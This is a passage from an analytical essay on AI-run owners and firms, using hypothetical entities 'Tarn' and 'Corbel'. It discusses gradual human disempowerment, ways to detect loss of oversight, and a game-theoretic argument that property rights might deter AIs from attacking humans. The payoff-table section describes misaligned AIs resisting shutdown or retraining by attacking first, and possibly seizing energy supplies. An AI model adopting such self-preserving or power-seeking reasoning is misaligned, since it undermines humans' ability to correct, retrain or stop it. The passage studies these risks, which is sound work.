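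Beneficiaries may also be afraid to act. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on government payments from AI-generated wealth, the government will gain power over them. A family that lives on payments from Tarn would have a similar problem, since closing Tarn might put their income at risk.

Some historical evidence fits the broader theory. Kulveit and colleagues cite governments funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is imperfect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. The theory may also assume too little disruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. A crash or scandal at one AI-run owner could lead trustees and lawmakers everywhere to re-examine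 the others.

A gradual loss of human control should be detectable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have organizations publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and whether anyone had ever tested the power to stop the system. For Tarn, the most useful figure might be how often the trustee had overruled the AI in the past ten years. Zero could mean that the AI was excellent or that nobody was reading the records, so a trustee should also test its ability to take over.

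### Could property give AIs a reason to keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that letting AIs own property could make people safer. They start from a world in which capable AIs have goals that people don't share. AI companies own these AIs and want to shut down or retrain any with the wrong goals. Such an AI has a reason to resist, and both sides have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs.

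| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000.

Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. People could still make the AIs work for them, but the AIs would get enough to make obeying better than fighting. In the example, people could give up 1,500 of their 5,000, so that an AI that obeyed would get 1,500 instead of the 1,000 it could get by fighting.

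But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey. People would then keep less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AIs alone. The AIs could then gain by attacking. People might also withdraw the right later, and the AIs would know this.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a new drug for computing power, and both sides would gain. Attacking would end all future trade. If trade is worth an extra 2,500 to each side over time, peace is worth 5,500 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But if either side expects the other to attack, it still does better to fight, so the two sides also need some reason to trust each other.

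Trade lasts only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI short of computer chips might hire people for similar reasons, even if it could do every job better. But if it is short of energy, the argument can fail, since people need energy to live. The AI might then prefer to take the power supply for itself.

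This argument seems to fit Tarn better than Corbel. Tarn's wealth consists of claims that courts enforce, so a war that destroyed the courts would destroy its fortune, while Corbel would still have its machines. An AI that holds shares in everything also loses wealth when any large part of the economy is destroyed.

But Tarn's interest in peace depends on who runs the courts. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and lawsuits for their own purposes, and eventually to help write, interpret and enforce the law. Tarn might then have a strong interest in property law but little in people.

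A holding structure could also obtain powers that Salib and Goldstein want to deny to AIs, namely the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their affairs private. They fear that an AI able to coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. Company law lets Tarn form subsidiaries, buy the firms that build its AI and keep much of its business confidential. Granting an AI ordinary property rights without limiting these powers would therefore give it more than Salib and Goldstein recommend.

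Their argument is theoretical and uses numbers they chose. They support it by observing that countries that trade heavily with each other seem less likely to go to war. That evidence is suggestive, but it concerns human beings. The Dutch East India Company also had property and contracts, and it still found conquest profitable.

### The conditions that matter

| Question | Effect on the comparison | Support |
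|---|---|---|
| Can the owner choose the firms' boards? | If so, the owner can act almost as directly as a firm | Evidence from pyramids |
| Can the firm's customers go elsewhere? | If not, competition does not restrain the firm either | Evidence from Standard Oil's loss of market share |
| Will a government run by people cancel or freeze shares when necessary? | If so, the owner is much easier to stop | Evidence from Japan and France |
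| Does someone understand and check the AI's decisions? | If not, the owner can go wrong for longer before anyone notices | Some evidence from shareholder voting; the rest is argument |
| Does one model run both the owner and its firms? | If so, the owner gains operating capacity but risks failing all at once | Argument, with slight support from the OpenAI incident |
| Does the AI gain more from law and trade than from force? | If so, ownership may make it safer | Argument from a model |

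An AI-run firm that nobody can replace looks more dangerous than an AI-run owner while people still run the courts and AI-run owners mostly hold small stakes. The firm can cause harm immediately, and stopping it could cause harm too. An AI-run owner with small stakes can do much less, and a government can take its shares away with little disruption.

An owner with controlling stakes would be more dangerous than an AI-run firm if AI also ran the firms it controlled and nobody effectively supervised the owner. It would control the kind of machines that make Corbel dangerous, and it could lose any one of its firms without losing its power. An owner could acquire controlling stakes through ordinary purchases. At current prices, Tarn could buy 51 percent of Corbel for $51 billion and still have $49 billion invested elsewhere.
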